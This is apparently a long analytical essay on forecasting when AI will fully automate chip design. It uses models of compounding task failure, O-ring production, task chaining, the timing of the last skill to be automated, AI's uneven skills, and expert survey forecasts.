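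Under the model, an agent can be highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. The same agent could do tasks of only about seven minutes with 99% success. Ord took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were bad at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, perhaps because they recover from mistakes more often.

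Ord has since changed this view. Gus Hamilton fitted the METR data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k. It is below 1 if the failure rate falls during a task, equal to 1 if the rate stays constant, and above 1 if it rises. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that agents probably become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

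The revision makes a large difference at high reliability. With k = 0.6, the agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks reaches 99% success only on tasks shorter than half a minute. Ord notes that another curve fits the data slightly better and gives a maximum task length 20 times as long. The data are therefore weak evidence of how the agent would perform at the reliability a chip company would need.

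A falling failure rate can also be an illusion, as Ord pointed out in a footnote in 2025. If half of all tasks are so easy that the agent never fails, and its chance of success on the other half halves every hour, average success is 75% for one-hour tasks, 62.5% for two-hour tasks and 56% for three-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to drop from 25% in the first hour to 17% in the second and 10% in the third, although it is constant within every task.

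Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like Hamilton's can't separate these explanations. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task. For the five strongest models in the older of two data sets, failure rates seemed to rise. But this reading assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts only an hour.

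Zhao tested that assumption on a chain of simple sums, each using the previous result. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task went on to 48 steps. A second model showed an even larger drop. In both models, the largest part of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A step can therefore become harder just because it belongs to a longer task. When that happens, a test of single steps will overestimate success on the whole task.

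When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and set the second half as a new task, the model's error rate fell back to that of a short task. Restarting this way requires a verified intermediate result. The evidence comes from one small model doing arithmetic, so it is uncertain whether the finding carries over to design work. If it does, checking helps more than the retry formula suggests, because it lets a machine treat a long project as several short ones.

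*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on four kinds of task and found that success fell by a constant factor per step, as simple multiplication predicts, in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff pattern, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length. Among the three tasks that the models worked through step by step, success fell fastest where one wrong edit spoiled everything after it. Multiplying the success rates of single steps therefore gives a reasonable first estimate, but a forecaster also needs to know whether early errors spread.

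### O-ring production

Economists have studied the same multiplication since Michael Kremer's paper *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). Kremer named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *O-ring production*, the qualities of all steps multiply:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here qᵢ is the quality of step i, and if any step has a quality of zero, the output is zero. Improving one step raises the output by the size of the improvement times the product of the other steps' qualities, so the same improvement adds more when the other steps are good. If the rest of a project has a combined quality of 0.5, raising the last step from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.05 to the output. If the rest is at 0.95, it adds 0.095.

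*Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who applies this to automation. When machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable. A chip company with excellent tools for everything except verification would therefore gain the most from good verification engineers, or from an AI system that could replace them.

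### Why a company may adopt machines in lumps

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to Kremer's model. A worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among n tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on each of the others and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out the algebra. The quality of a task done by hand is a × (hours spent on it), where a is the worker's productivity. With h hours in all, the worker gives each task h/n hours, so output is (ah/n)ⁿ. If k machines of quality θ each take over one task, output becomes:

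θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a job has four tasks, each with an initial quality of 1, and output is the product of the four qualities, so it is also 1. If a machine does one task exactly as well as the worker, the worker can spend a third of their time on each of the other tasks instead of a quarter. The quality of those tasks rises to 4/3, and output rises to (4/3)³, or 2.37. Leaving aside its cost, a much worse machine could still be useful, because output rises as long as the machine's quality is above 0.42.

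With two such machines, the worker has twice as much time for each remaining task, and output rises to 4. The second machine adds 1.63, more than the 1.37 that the first one added. Suppose each machine costs 1.5, in units of the original output. One machine doesn't pay for itself, but two together just break even. Once gradual improvement makes the machines even slightly better than that, the company goes from no machines to two at once.

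Ignoring wages, a machine has to meet a higher standard on the last task than on the earlier ones, because it has to match a worker who is fully focused on that task. With three machines in place, the worker spends all the available time on the remaining task and does it four times as well as before. Replacing the worker with a fourth machine of quality 1 would cut output from 4 to 1.

Wages have the opposite effect. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* points out that a company has more reason to pay for automating a worker's last remaining task, because it can then save the worker's entire pay. A reader's comment on the article concludes that workers in such jobs would become increasingly valuable until machines suddenly replaced them. That is plausible if the machine comes close to the quality of a worker focused on that task, at a much lower cost. Otherwise, the company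 would keep the worker even though a machine could do the task acceptably.

The numbers in the example are too large for most engineering work, because the formula lets quality grow in proportion to time without limit, while a success rate can't go above 100%. If an engineer does four steps at 95% each, the whole works 81% of the time. If machines take over two of those steps at 95% and the engineer uses the free time to make the other two perfect, the whole works 90% of the time, which is a gain but far from a quadrupling. The focus mechanism matters most where people now do the work badly because they lack time. Verification may be such a case, as there is always another scenario to think of.

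*The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans's plain account of the model, says only that adoption "can be lumpy". His *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) finds that lumpy adoption is less common when companies can move tasks between jobs. Smooth technical progress then mostly shifts job boundaries gradually. Abrupt reorganisation happens when the number of jobs changes or when standard interfaces make the work easier to split. Chip design has many standard interfaces, such as the netlist that synthesis passes to layout, so it may be more prone to abrupt changes than work with vaguer handovers.

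### Chains of neighbouring steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) derives lumps from checking, whereas Gans and Goldfarb derive them from the worker's time. The paper treats production as a fixed sequence of steps that must all be completed. A person can do a step by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or let the AI system do several neighbouring steps in a row and check only the last result. The paper calls the third option an AI chain.

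If each attempt takes time t to prompt and check, and the AI succeeds with probability q, a person who keeps trying until it succeeds spends t/q on average. In a chain of steps, the person checks only the final step, but all the steps must succeed in the same attempt, so the expected time is t divided by the product of their success rates. Making the chain longer therefore saves checks but makes each attempt more likely to fail.

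One of their examples has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check | AI success rate | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is considered separately, a person should do the first two and leave the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 units of human time. When AI does all three in a chain, only 26% of attempts succeed, but each attempt takes just 4 units of human time, so the expected total is 15.6. Letting AI attempt the second step, which it usually fails, therefore takes less human time than stopping the chain for a person to do it.

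The order of the steps also matters, which a count of the skills AI has mastered would not show. Demirer and colleagues consider four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the two that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI can do them as a chain, and the total falls to about 24.

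Another example shows how a smooth improvement in AI can change the division of work. A job has an easy step and a hard one, and a single number between 0 and 1 represents the general quality of AI. Below 0.5, people do everything by hand, which takes 14 units of time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does the easy step, and the total slowly falls to 10.3. Above that, AI does both steps in a chain, and the total falls to 4 as quality reaches 1, so this last small improvement saves more time than all the progress before it.

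Both arrangements take equally long at the moment of change, so the total time doesn't jump, but the time saved by each further improvement does. A company could therefore reorganise overnight and become more productive only gradually, even though the number of steps that people still do would change suddenly.

The evidence is indirect but consistent with the theory. Demirer and colleagues combined a US government database of the tasks in each occupation with ratings of what AI can do and Anthropic's data on what people use its models for. They took the order of the steps from documented business processes and, for other occupations, from a language model. Steps done by AI came in unbroken runs more often than expected by chance. Similar steps were more likely to be done by AI when the steps next to them were too. AI was used less in workflows where the steps suited to it were scattered,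 even when the share of such steps was the same.

Runs might also arise because neighbouring steps have something in common, such as software or files, even if grouping them saves no checks. Comparing similar steps in different workflows reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The language model may also have put steps in the wrong order, although Demirer and colleagues found that its order largely agreed with records of real work. Their data describe present use of AI across many occupations but don't show a company crossing any of the predicted thresholds.

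The theory also assumes that the person checking the final result catches every failure, and that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step. Both assumptions are doubtful in chip design. In the three-step example, 74% of attempts fail. If the checker caught only 90% of those failures, the retry formula implies that 22% of the accepted results would be wrong. Checking a finished layout is also much harder than checking a small piece of RTL. Long chains will therefore be worthwhile in chip design only when the final check is both quick and very reliable.

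### Averaging, multiplying or taking the minimum

A forecaster who has a score for every skill still has to combine the scores into one number. The method of combining them can determine whether the forecast shows smooth progress or a late jump. The table compares three methods for a task with five activities.

| Scores of the five activities | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 100%, one at 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
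| All at 90% | 90% | 59% | 90% |
| Four at 90%, one at 50% | 82% | 33% | 50% |

Averaging over activities, weighted by the time each one takes, is a good way to estimate the hours saved by automation, because each automated activity saves its own hours regardless of the others. But this average doesn't show whether machines can complete a task autonomously, since it can be 80% for a task they can never finish.

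When errors are independent, the success rate for completing the whole task autonomously can be estimated by multiplying the success rates of its steps. The lowest of those rates is an upper limit, which the whole task reaches only if the other steps fail only when the weakest one does. This minimum identifies the bottleneck skill but leaves out the small errors that add up in other steps. For example, twenty steps at 90% have a minimum of 90%, but the whole task would succeed only 12% of the time if the steps failed independently.

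Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, use the minimum and defend it with the first case in the table. They divided 923 occupations into 2,087 work activities and had four language models rate how well AI can do each activity and how much harm a failure could cause. A fixed rule turned the two ratings into a score between 0 and 1, with 0 for any activity in which a failure could injure or kill someone. They then gave each task the lowest score among its activities. Only 4.4% of occupations scored 0.6 or more, and data scientists scored highest, at 0.71.

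The minimum applies only within a task. To score an occupation, Gao and Huang average the scores of its tasks, weighted by importance. They argue that AI takes over occupations gradually, one action at a time, but their averaging makes a gradual result likely whatever happens inside each task. The result also depends on where one task ends and the next begins. Suppose machines can do 12 of the 13 stages of chip design perfectly and the other not at all. The score is 92% if the stages count as 13 equally important tasks, but zero if they count as a single task.

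## When the last skill is likely to be automated

Forecasting when machines will complete a whole design requires combining the uncertain dates at which each sub-skill will be automated, whereas an average, a product or a minimum combines scores at one moment. If every sub-skill is essential, the whole task can't be automated until the last sub-skill is, which will probably be well after the date for a typical one.

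Suppose a chip project needs ten skills, and machines have a 50% chance of mastering each one by 2035. If the skills are independent, the chance that machines have mastered all ten by then is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. A 50% chance of mastering all ten would require a 93% chance for each.

### The latest of ten dates

The delay in years depends on how the dates vary. Suppose the ten dates are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of three years. Each date then has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 2032 and 2038. On average, the latest date falls 1.54 standard deviations after 2035, and the second latest falls 1.00 standard deviation after it. So machines should master the last skill about 4.6 years after 2035 and 1.6 years after the ninth skill.

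Now suppose that the dates depend partly on a shared cause, such as the general pace of AI progress. Correlation measures how closely they move together, from 0 for independent dates to 1 for dates that always shift by the same amount. At a correlation of 0.75, three quarters of the variance in each date comes from the shared cause. Because that cause moves all ten dates equally, only the remaining quarter spreads them apart, with a standard deviation of 3 × √0.25, or 1.5 years. The last skill therefore comes 2.3 years after the average, half the gap for independent dates. The chance that machines master all ten skills by 2035 rises from 0.1% to about 20%.

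Some skills may instead each have to wait for a separate discovery that is equally likely in every year. The waits then follow an exponential distribution. If the average wait is w and n skills remain, the next discovery takes w/n on average. For ten skills, the expected gaps are w/10, w/9 and so on up to w. The last gap is expected to be as long as the average wait for a single skill, whether the list has ten skills or a thousand.

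The table compares the three cases, each with a standard deviation of three years. In the exponential case, the average wait is therefore also three years.

| How the ten dates vary | Last skill, years after the average date | Last skill, years after the ninth |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Normal, correlation 0.75 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Exponential, independent | 5.8 | 3.0 |

In the first case, the hours saved rise over about nine years, fastest around the average date. Under Amdahl's law, once nine of its ten equal skills are automated, a project runs at 9.2 times its original speed for a year and a half, until automating the last skill raises that to 100 times. With a correlation of 0.75, the whole process takes under five years, and the wait for the last skill is less than ten months. In hindsight, that might well look sudden, even though machines mastered the skills one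 by one.

The exponential case has the longest plateau. Machines master six of the ten skills in the first two and a half years, on average, and need more than six further years for the other four, so fast early progress is a poor guide to when the last skill will be automated. The expected wait for the last skill also doesn't shrink as time passes. After five years without the discovery, a forecaster should still expect to wait three more. A forecaster who is unsure how hard the skill is should expect to wait longer still, because a skill that machines haven't mastered after years is probably one of the hard ones.

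When the dates are correlated, early results also help predict later ones. At a correlation of 0.75, if machines master one skill four years ahead of its expected date, the forecaster should bring every other date forward by three years. If the dates were independent, the early success would be no reason to change the others. But a shared cause also makes the last date less certain, because delays in some skills no longer offset early arrivals in others. The standard deviation of the last date is 1.8 years in the independent normal case and 2.7 years in the correlated one.

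All three cases give the ten skills the same expected date of automation, but forecasters often have reason to think that one skill is much harder to automate than the rest. If nine skills are centred on 2035 and the tenth on 2045, the average date for automating the last skill is almost exactly 2045, and the uncertainty about the other nine hardly matters. The forecaster should then spend most of their effort on forecasting the tenth skill.

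Splitting skills into smaller pieces can also make the forecast too late. With 100 independent skills, the last one is automated 7.5 years after the average, compared with 4.6 years for ten. A forecaster who splits each of the ten skills into ten pieces, and gives each piece the old date and its own independent error, therefore moves the forecast date of full automation back by about three years just by making a longer list. Pieces of one skill usually depend on the same things, so their dates should have a correlation close to 1.

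### What ties the dates together

For most of the history of design software, each skill had its own program. A better program for placing gates didn't improve the programs for writing tests, so the dates when different skills were automated depended on few shared factors besides the speed of computers. General AI models link these dates more closely, because training one model on text, code and images can make it better at writing RTL, writing test programs and reading specifications all at once. The skills also depend on the same supply of computing power and investment, so a shortage of AI chips would delay all of them.

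AI that speeds up AI research would be another shared cause, because it would bring forward the automation of most remaining skills together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction, gave 8%, which rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The report also gives two reasons such a speed-up might not happen: researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

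Nobody has measured the correlation between the skills of chip design, so 0.75 is only an illustration. The correlation is probably higher among skills that consist of reading and writing text on a computer than across the whole list.

### What pulls them apart

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts fairly easily, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. He argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving in animals, so these now feel effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it. How hard a skill feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to automate.

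Moravec's paradox is more useful for explaining past results than for forecasting. People remember the surprising cases, but many skills have been easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. The evolutionary argument for the paradox also concerns perception and movement, and chip design needs little of either outside the laboratory. The paradox is still a reason for caution in forecasts about floorplanning, where engineers rely on spatial judgement that they find hard to put into words.

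Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made a broader case in an October 2025 talk, published as *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. "Jagged" means that AI does some tasks very well and fails at others that seem equally hard to people. Leading models of 2024 answered about half the questions on a test of PhD-level science but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. In another example, Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop. Claude chose the stock, set prices and chatted with customers, but it sold metal cubes at a loss and failed to accept an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15.

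Such examples date quickly, and the causes Toner proposes matter more. One is how easily a developer can check the result. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, works best where a program can immediately check whether an answer is right, as in mathematics and coding. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy works. Another cause is context. Engineers can paste a code base into a model's input, but Toner describes a colleague who manages research grants through several awkward websites, with partly outdated guidance, and has to know whom to ask for an exception.

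Toner's third cause is adversaries. The people around a scientist's AI assistant want it to succeed, but a military system or a public website has to withstand attempts to make it fail. The fourth is physical work, in which Toner includes some work that looks purely mental. For example, an experienced scientist's advice on a laboratory set-up draws on 40 or 50 years of building apparatus and finding out why it didn't work, even though it counts as a task that AI could do remotely because the scientist can give it by video call.

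Chip design skills differ fairly clearly in how much these causes affect them. RTL and layout have fast automatic checks, such as simulation and timing analysis. Architects get their most important feedback years after a decision, when customers buy the product or don't. Much of the context for an architectural choice is also in the memories of people who worked on earlier chips. Finding faults in the first silicon requires equipment, physical tests and tacit knowledge. Chip companies keep most of their designs secret, so AI developers have much less RTL than ordinary software to train models on. Adversaries matter little, except to engineers who protect chips against attacks.

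In verification, AI may take over writing and running tests well before it can judge when a team has tested enough. Once a test exposes an error, software can confirm it and reward the model that found it, but no automatic score shows which situations nobody thought to test. A forecaster who lists verification as a single skill would miss this gap.

### Will the gaps last?

In the talk, Toner says that continued jaggedness in AI's abilities is compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all things, and with great disruption in the near term. Toner argues that the order in which new abilities arrive, and the time between them, deserve more attention than the end point.

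Some people expect that once AI can automate AI research, it will fix its own remaining weaknesses. Toner grants that they might be right, but they assume that AI research itself requires no skill that is especially hard to automate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names vague goals and slow feedback as bottlenecks, and these are close to Toner's reasons for expecting AI's abilities to be uneven. If they also delay the automation of AI research, AI will be late to fix its other weaknesses.

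Recent history is good evidence that particular gaps in AI's skills close. In 2021 AI could write only short pieces of code under close supervision, and by 2025 it was completing software tasks on its own. It went from unreliable arithmetic to original mathematics in about five years. Anyone who assumed in 2021 that AI would improve only at what it already did well would have missed its most important new skills. But this history doesn't show that all the gaps close at about the same time, which would have to happen for the last skill to be automated soon after the others.

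The length of a gap also depends on how fast AI improves overall. Suppose the hardest skill in a project needs eight times as much AI capability, by some measure, as the easiest. The gap between them lasts three years if capability doubles every year, but only one if it doubles every four months. Tom Davidson's model of AI progress uses a gap of this kind, between AI that can do a fifth of the work and AI that can do all of it. A faster pace could therefore shorten the waits between skills even if AI remains as uneven at any given moment as Toner expects. This applies only to skills that improve with general capability, so it excludes steps such as a stress test on a packaged chip, which better AI doesn't shorten.

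### Does splitting a forecast make it better?

People can estimate an unknown quantity by breaking it into parts. To estimate how many packs of film a country buys, for example, one can multiply the number of households by the share that own a camera and the number of packs each owner uses. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong, in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), reanalysed two earlier studies and found that multiplying parts improved accuracy on nine problems whose answers were both extreme, such as very large numbers, and highly uncertain, but not on six others. In their own experiments, it again helped with extreme and uncertain values but often made other estimates worse. A later review by MacGregor warned that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction.

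The date on which machines can design a chip alone is uncertain, which favours splitting the forecast into parts. But the people in these studies multiplied their parts, whereas the date for the whole task is the latest of the dates for its skills. In a sum or a product, a guess that is too high can offset one that is too low, but a maximum depends only on the latest guess, which is especially likely to be too late. If the true dates of ten skills were all 2035 and the guesses had independent errors with a standard deviation of two years, the latest guess would be 2038 on average.

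Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the chance that at least one skill will be automated later than expected. If a forecaster's best guess for each of ten skills is 2035, and each guess is sound, they may conclude that machines will have all ten by 2035. In the independent normal case, that date is 4.6 years too early.

Another problem with probabilities is that a long enough list of necessary conditions can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages. A 50% chance of surviving each stage gave Trump an overall chance of about 2%. He won the nomination the following year. One failed forecast doesn't prove a method wrong, but the stages were not independent, because a candidate who survives five of them has shown strengths that help in the sixth.

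*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, applies the same method to AI. They named ten conditions, including the invention of the necessary algorithms, cheap robots, enough chips and power, and no severe delays from war or regulation. They gave each a probability between 16% and 95%, conditional on the earlier ones, and the product was 0.4%. This result is very sensitive to the inputs. Halving the chance of failure at each step would raise the product thirtyfold, to about 12%.

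Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right to use conditional probabilities, but these are hard to estimate because they can be far from the unconditional ones. With ten skills at a correlation of 0.75, machines have a 50% chance of mastering the tenth by 2035, but about a 96% chance if they have mastered the other nine by then. Few people would raise their estimate that far without doing the calculation. A condition may also turn out to be unnecessary, because a company can redesign the work to avoid the missing skill.

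Accounting for skills missing from the list, by contrast, moves the forecast later. If the forecaster listed ten skills and overlooked ten more of the same kind, the last date moves later by only one year in the independent normal case and by two in the exponential case. The shift is larger if the overlooked skills are harder to automate than the listed ones. There is reason to expect this, because forecasters list the skills they can name, and tacit skills, which people use without being able to describe them, are hard both to name and to automate.

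A forecaster can guard against both errors by estimating when the whole task will be automated both directly and from its component skills. If the two estimates differ widely, either the skills depend on each other more than the calculation assumes or the list of skills is wrong. Surveys of AI researchers have found such a gap, and it is large.

### Every task, or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks some of them when unaided machines will "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a milestone it calls high-level machine intelligence. It asks others when labour will be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the years by which the researchers, taken together, saw a 50% chance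 of each milestone.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which had 352 respondents. The 2023 survey had 2,778. The forecasts put the automation of all occupations later than the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This gap is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task could also do every occupation, and the forecast for occupations should be no later than the one for tasks.

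*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the time needed for deployment should not account for a delay in the survey's forecasts, because the question told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway.

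The order of the questions may also explain the difference. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents had to do the same for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. This may have led them to picture particular jobs and ask which would be automated last. Respondents asked about "every task" may have pictured a generally capable machine without searching for the hardest task. If so, the occupations group gave roughly the date for the last skill, while the tasks group gave a date closer to that for a typical skill. This is a guess about what respondents were thinking, but it fits the pattern at lower probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 10% chance of reaching the tasks milestone by 2027 and the occupations milestone by 2037, only ten years apart.

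Estimates of the gap's exact size are unreliable. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts had to fit a curve to each set of answers and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps involve judgement calls. Dates a century away probably depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Still, the gap has appeared in three surveys and is too large for curve fitting alone to explain.

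These dates are now mainly of historical interest. AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and summed up their views in the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the central estimates of prediction markets and models based on computing power in the 2030s, although their definitions of general AI differ.

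Newer surveys also cover abilities that a test can measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to reach an 80% success rate by 2030 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. For the end of 2026, all three groups expected AI to manage tasks of three to four hours at that success rate.

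### How recent forecasts fared

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. For example, AI reached three hours in April 2026, eight months earlier than forecast. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

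Todd predicted faster progress than most, but AI improved even faster. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd gives two reasons for these misses. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and Todd hadn't fully appreciated that on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

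The direction of the forecast errors matters more than their size for estimating when the last skill will be automated. If progress in mathematics, programming and long tasks had been independent, some of these skills should have arrived earlier than forecast and others later. Most arrived earlier, as would be expected if their progress had a strong shared cause.

The comparison exaggerates this for two reasons. All three skills have answers that a program can check, so they are weak evidence about the skills that Toner expects to lag. Todd also scored the forecasts in October 2026, when a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too slow but not yet too fast. The timing can't explain a miss as large as 94% against 32%.

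Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. Forecasters expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, and it scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a hacking test, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. The larger errors were again underestimates.

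Mathematics shows how badly people can misjudge the time between the automation of two skills. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to, by 2040. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a famous problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly in the belief that original insight might lag well behind the ability to solve hard problems with known answers. A list of sub-skills would have given these two abilities dates years apart, but AI apparently reached both levels in the same month.

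A better test of how closely AI's skills improve together would also cover work that is harder to check. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) comes closer to this, with predictions in game playing, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. In each area, the author chose one task that they thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If AI managed the harder task in some areas but failed the easier one in others, its skills would be further apart than the author expected.

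Forecasts about the whole economy have been more accurate than those about single skills. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. AI has gained skills earlier than forecast without a large effect on either, as one would expect if weak links hold back the economy, although 18 months is a short time for any technology to show up in national statistics.

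## How people, investment and redesign work around a missing skill

While machines lack one skill, they keep improving at the others. If the last skill arrives years late, the first machine that can do the whole task may be far better than people at most of it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a 2018 review of reasons to expect sudden jumps on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), calls this the "uneven skills" argument. To replace a person, a system needs a minimum level of every ability the task requires, and by the time its weakest ability reaches that level, some of the others are far above it. If nobody can use the system before then, all the extra ability becomes available at once.

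The review uses self-driving cars as an example. They may be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they can drive safely in all circumstances, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when they become common. Chip design could work the same way. If machines match people at layout in 2030, double their speed every year and master verification only in 2035, the first complete machine designer will do layout 32 times as fast as a person.

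AI Impacts gives two replies to the argument that uneven skills cause large jumps. The first is that the argument applies whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common, so if large jumps are rare, uneven skills can't cause them often. The second and main reply is that a new technology seldom has to replace people all at once. People can use a machine's strong abilities early and supply the missing ones themselves. For example, drivers already navigate by computer, so self-driving cars won't bring a jump in navigation.

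AI Impacts concedes an exception to the second reply. If a computer is fast but can't drive safely, a human driver can't gain its speed while still doing the steering. People can use a machine's knowledge or vision, but a process that waits for a person at every step can go no faster than that person.

### When a person can fill the gap

Putting a person into an automated process is worthwhile only if it adds less work than the machine saves. The engineer has to explain earlier decisions and the reasons for them when handing a step to the machine, then understand what the machine did when taking the work back. Gans includes a similar burden in his model of how tasks form jobs. When several workers split a job, each one who receives work has to reconstruct what came before.

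Suppose a project has four steps in a row, and each takes an engineer ten hours. A machine that has learned a step does it instantly, but the engineer spends five hours briefing the machine and six hours reviewing the result. As in the chains that Demirer and colleagues describe, neighbouring steps done by the machine need only one briefing and one review. The engineer therefore keeps doing a single step by hand, since handing it over would take 11 hours instead of ten, but saves nine hours by handing over two neighbouring steps, which also takes 11 hours instead of 20.

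The table shows the hours of human work that remain as machines master the steps, if the engineer always picks the quickest arrangement.

| Order of mastery and length of handover | After one step | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, with 11 hours | 40 | 31 | 21 | 11 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4, with 11 hours | 40 | 40 | 21 | 11 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4, with 3 hours | 33 | 26 | 13 | 3 |

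In the second row, machines can do half of the steps, but the engineer saves no time. Automating the next step saves 19 hours, although that step took only ten, because it and the steps on either side now form a run long enough to be worth handing over. With three-hour handovers, automating the steps in the same order saves seven, seven, 13 and ten hours. Most of the unevenness therefore comes from the time it takes to hand work over.

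These figures assume that the machine succeeds on the first attempt. If the engineer must repeat the briefing and review after every failure, handing over two neighbouring steps saves time only when the machine succeeds at each step more than 74% of the time. At 70%, the handover takes over 22 hours on average, longer than doing both steps by hand.

In chip design, handovers are probably easy between stages and hard within them. RTL, netlists and layouts have standard formats, so an engineer can pick up a finished netlist and carry on. An engineer who takes over a half-finished search for an error has to work out what the design is doing and what the previous engineer or machine has already ruled out. People should therefore find it easier to take on a whole stage that machines can't do than to supply one missing skill within a stage, such as judging whether a team has tested enough.

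Review time varies just as much. If a proof engine finds an input that breaks the design, an engineer can run that input in simulation and watch the failure. An engineer approving an automatically generated architecture must repeat much of the reasoning behind it, so automation saves little time.

Differences in speed matter most when steps repeat in a loop. Suppose a tool lays out a circuit and measures its timing in one minute, and an engineer then takes an hour to decide what to change. The engineer and the tool complete about eight rounds in an eight-hour day, and making the tool instant would hardly help. If a machine learns to make the decision in a minute too, the loop can run day and night and complete 720 rounds a day, about 90 times as many, even though the engineer could already do the step that was automated.

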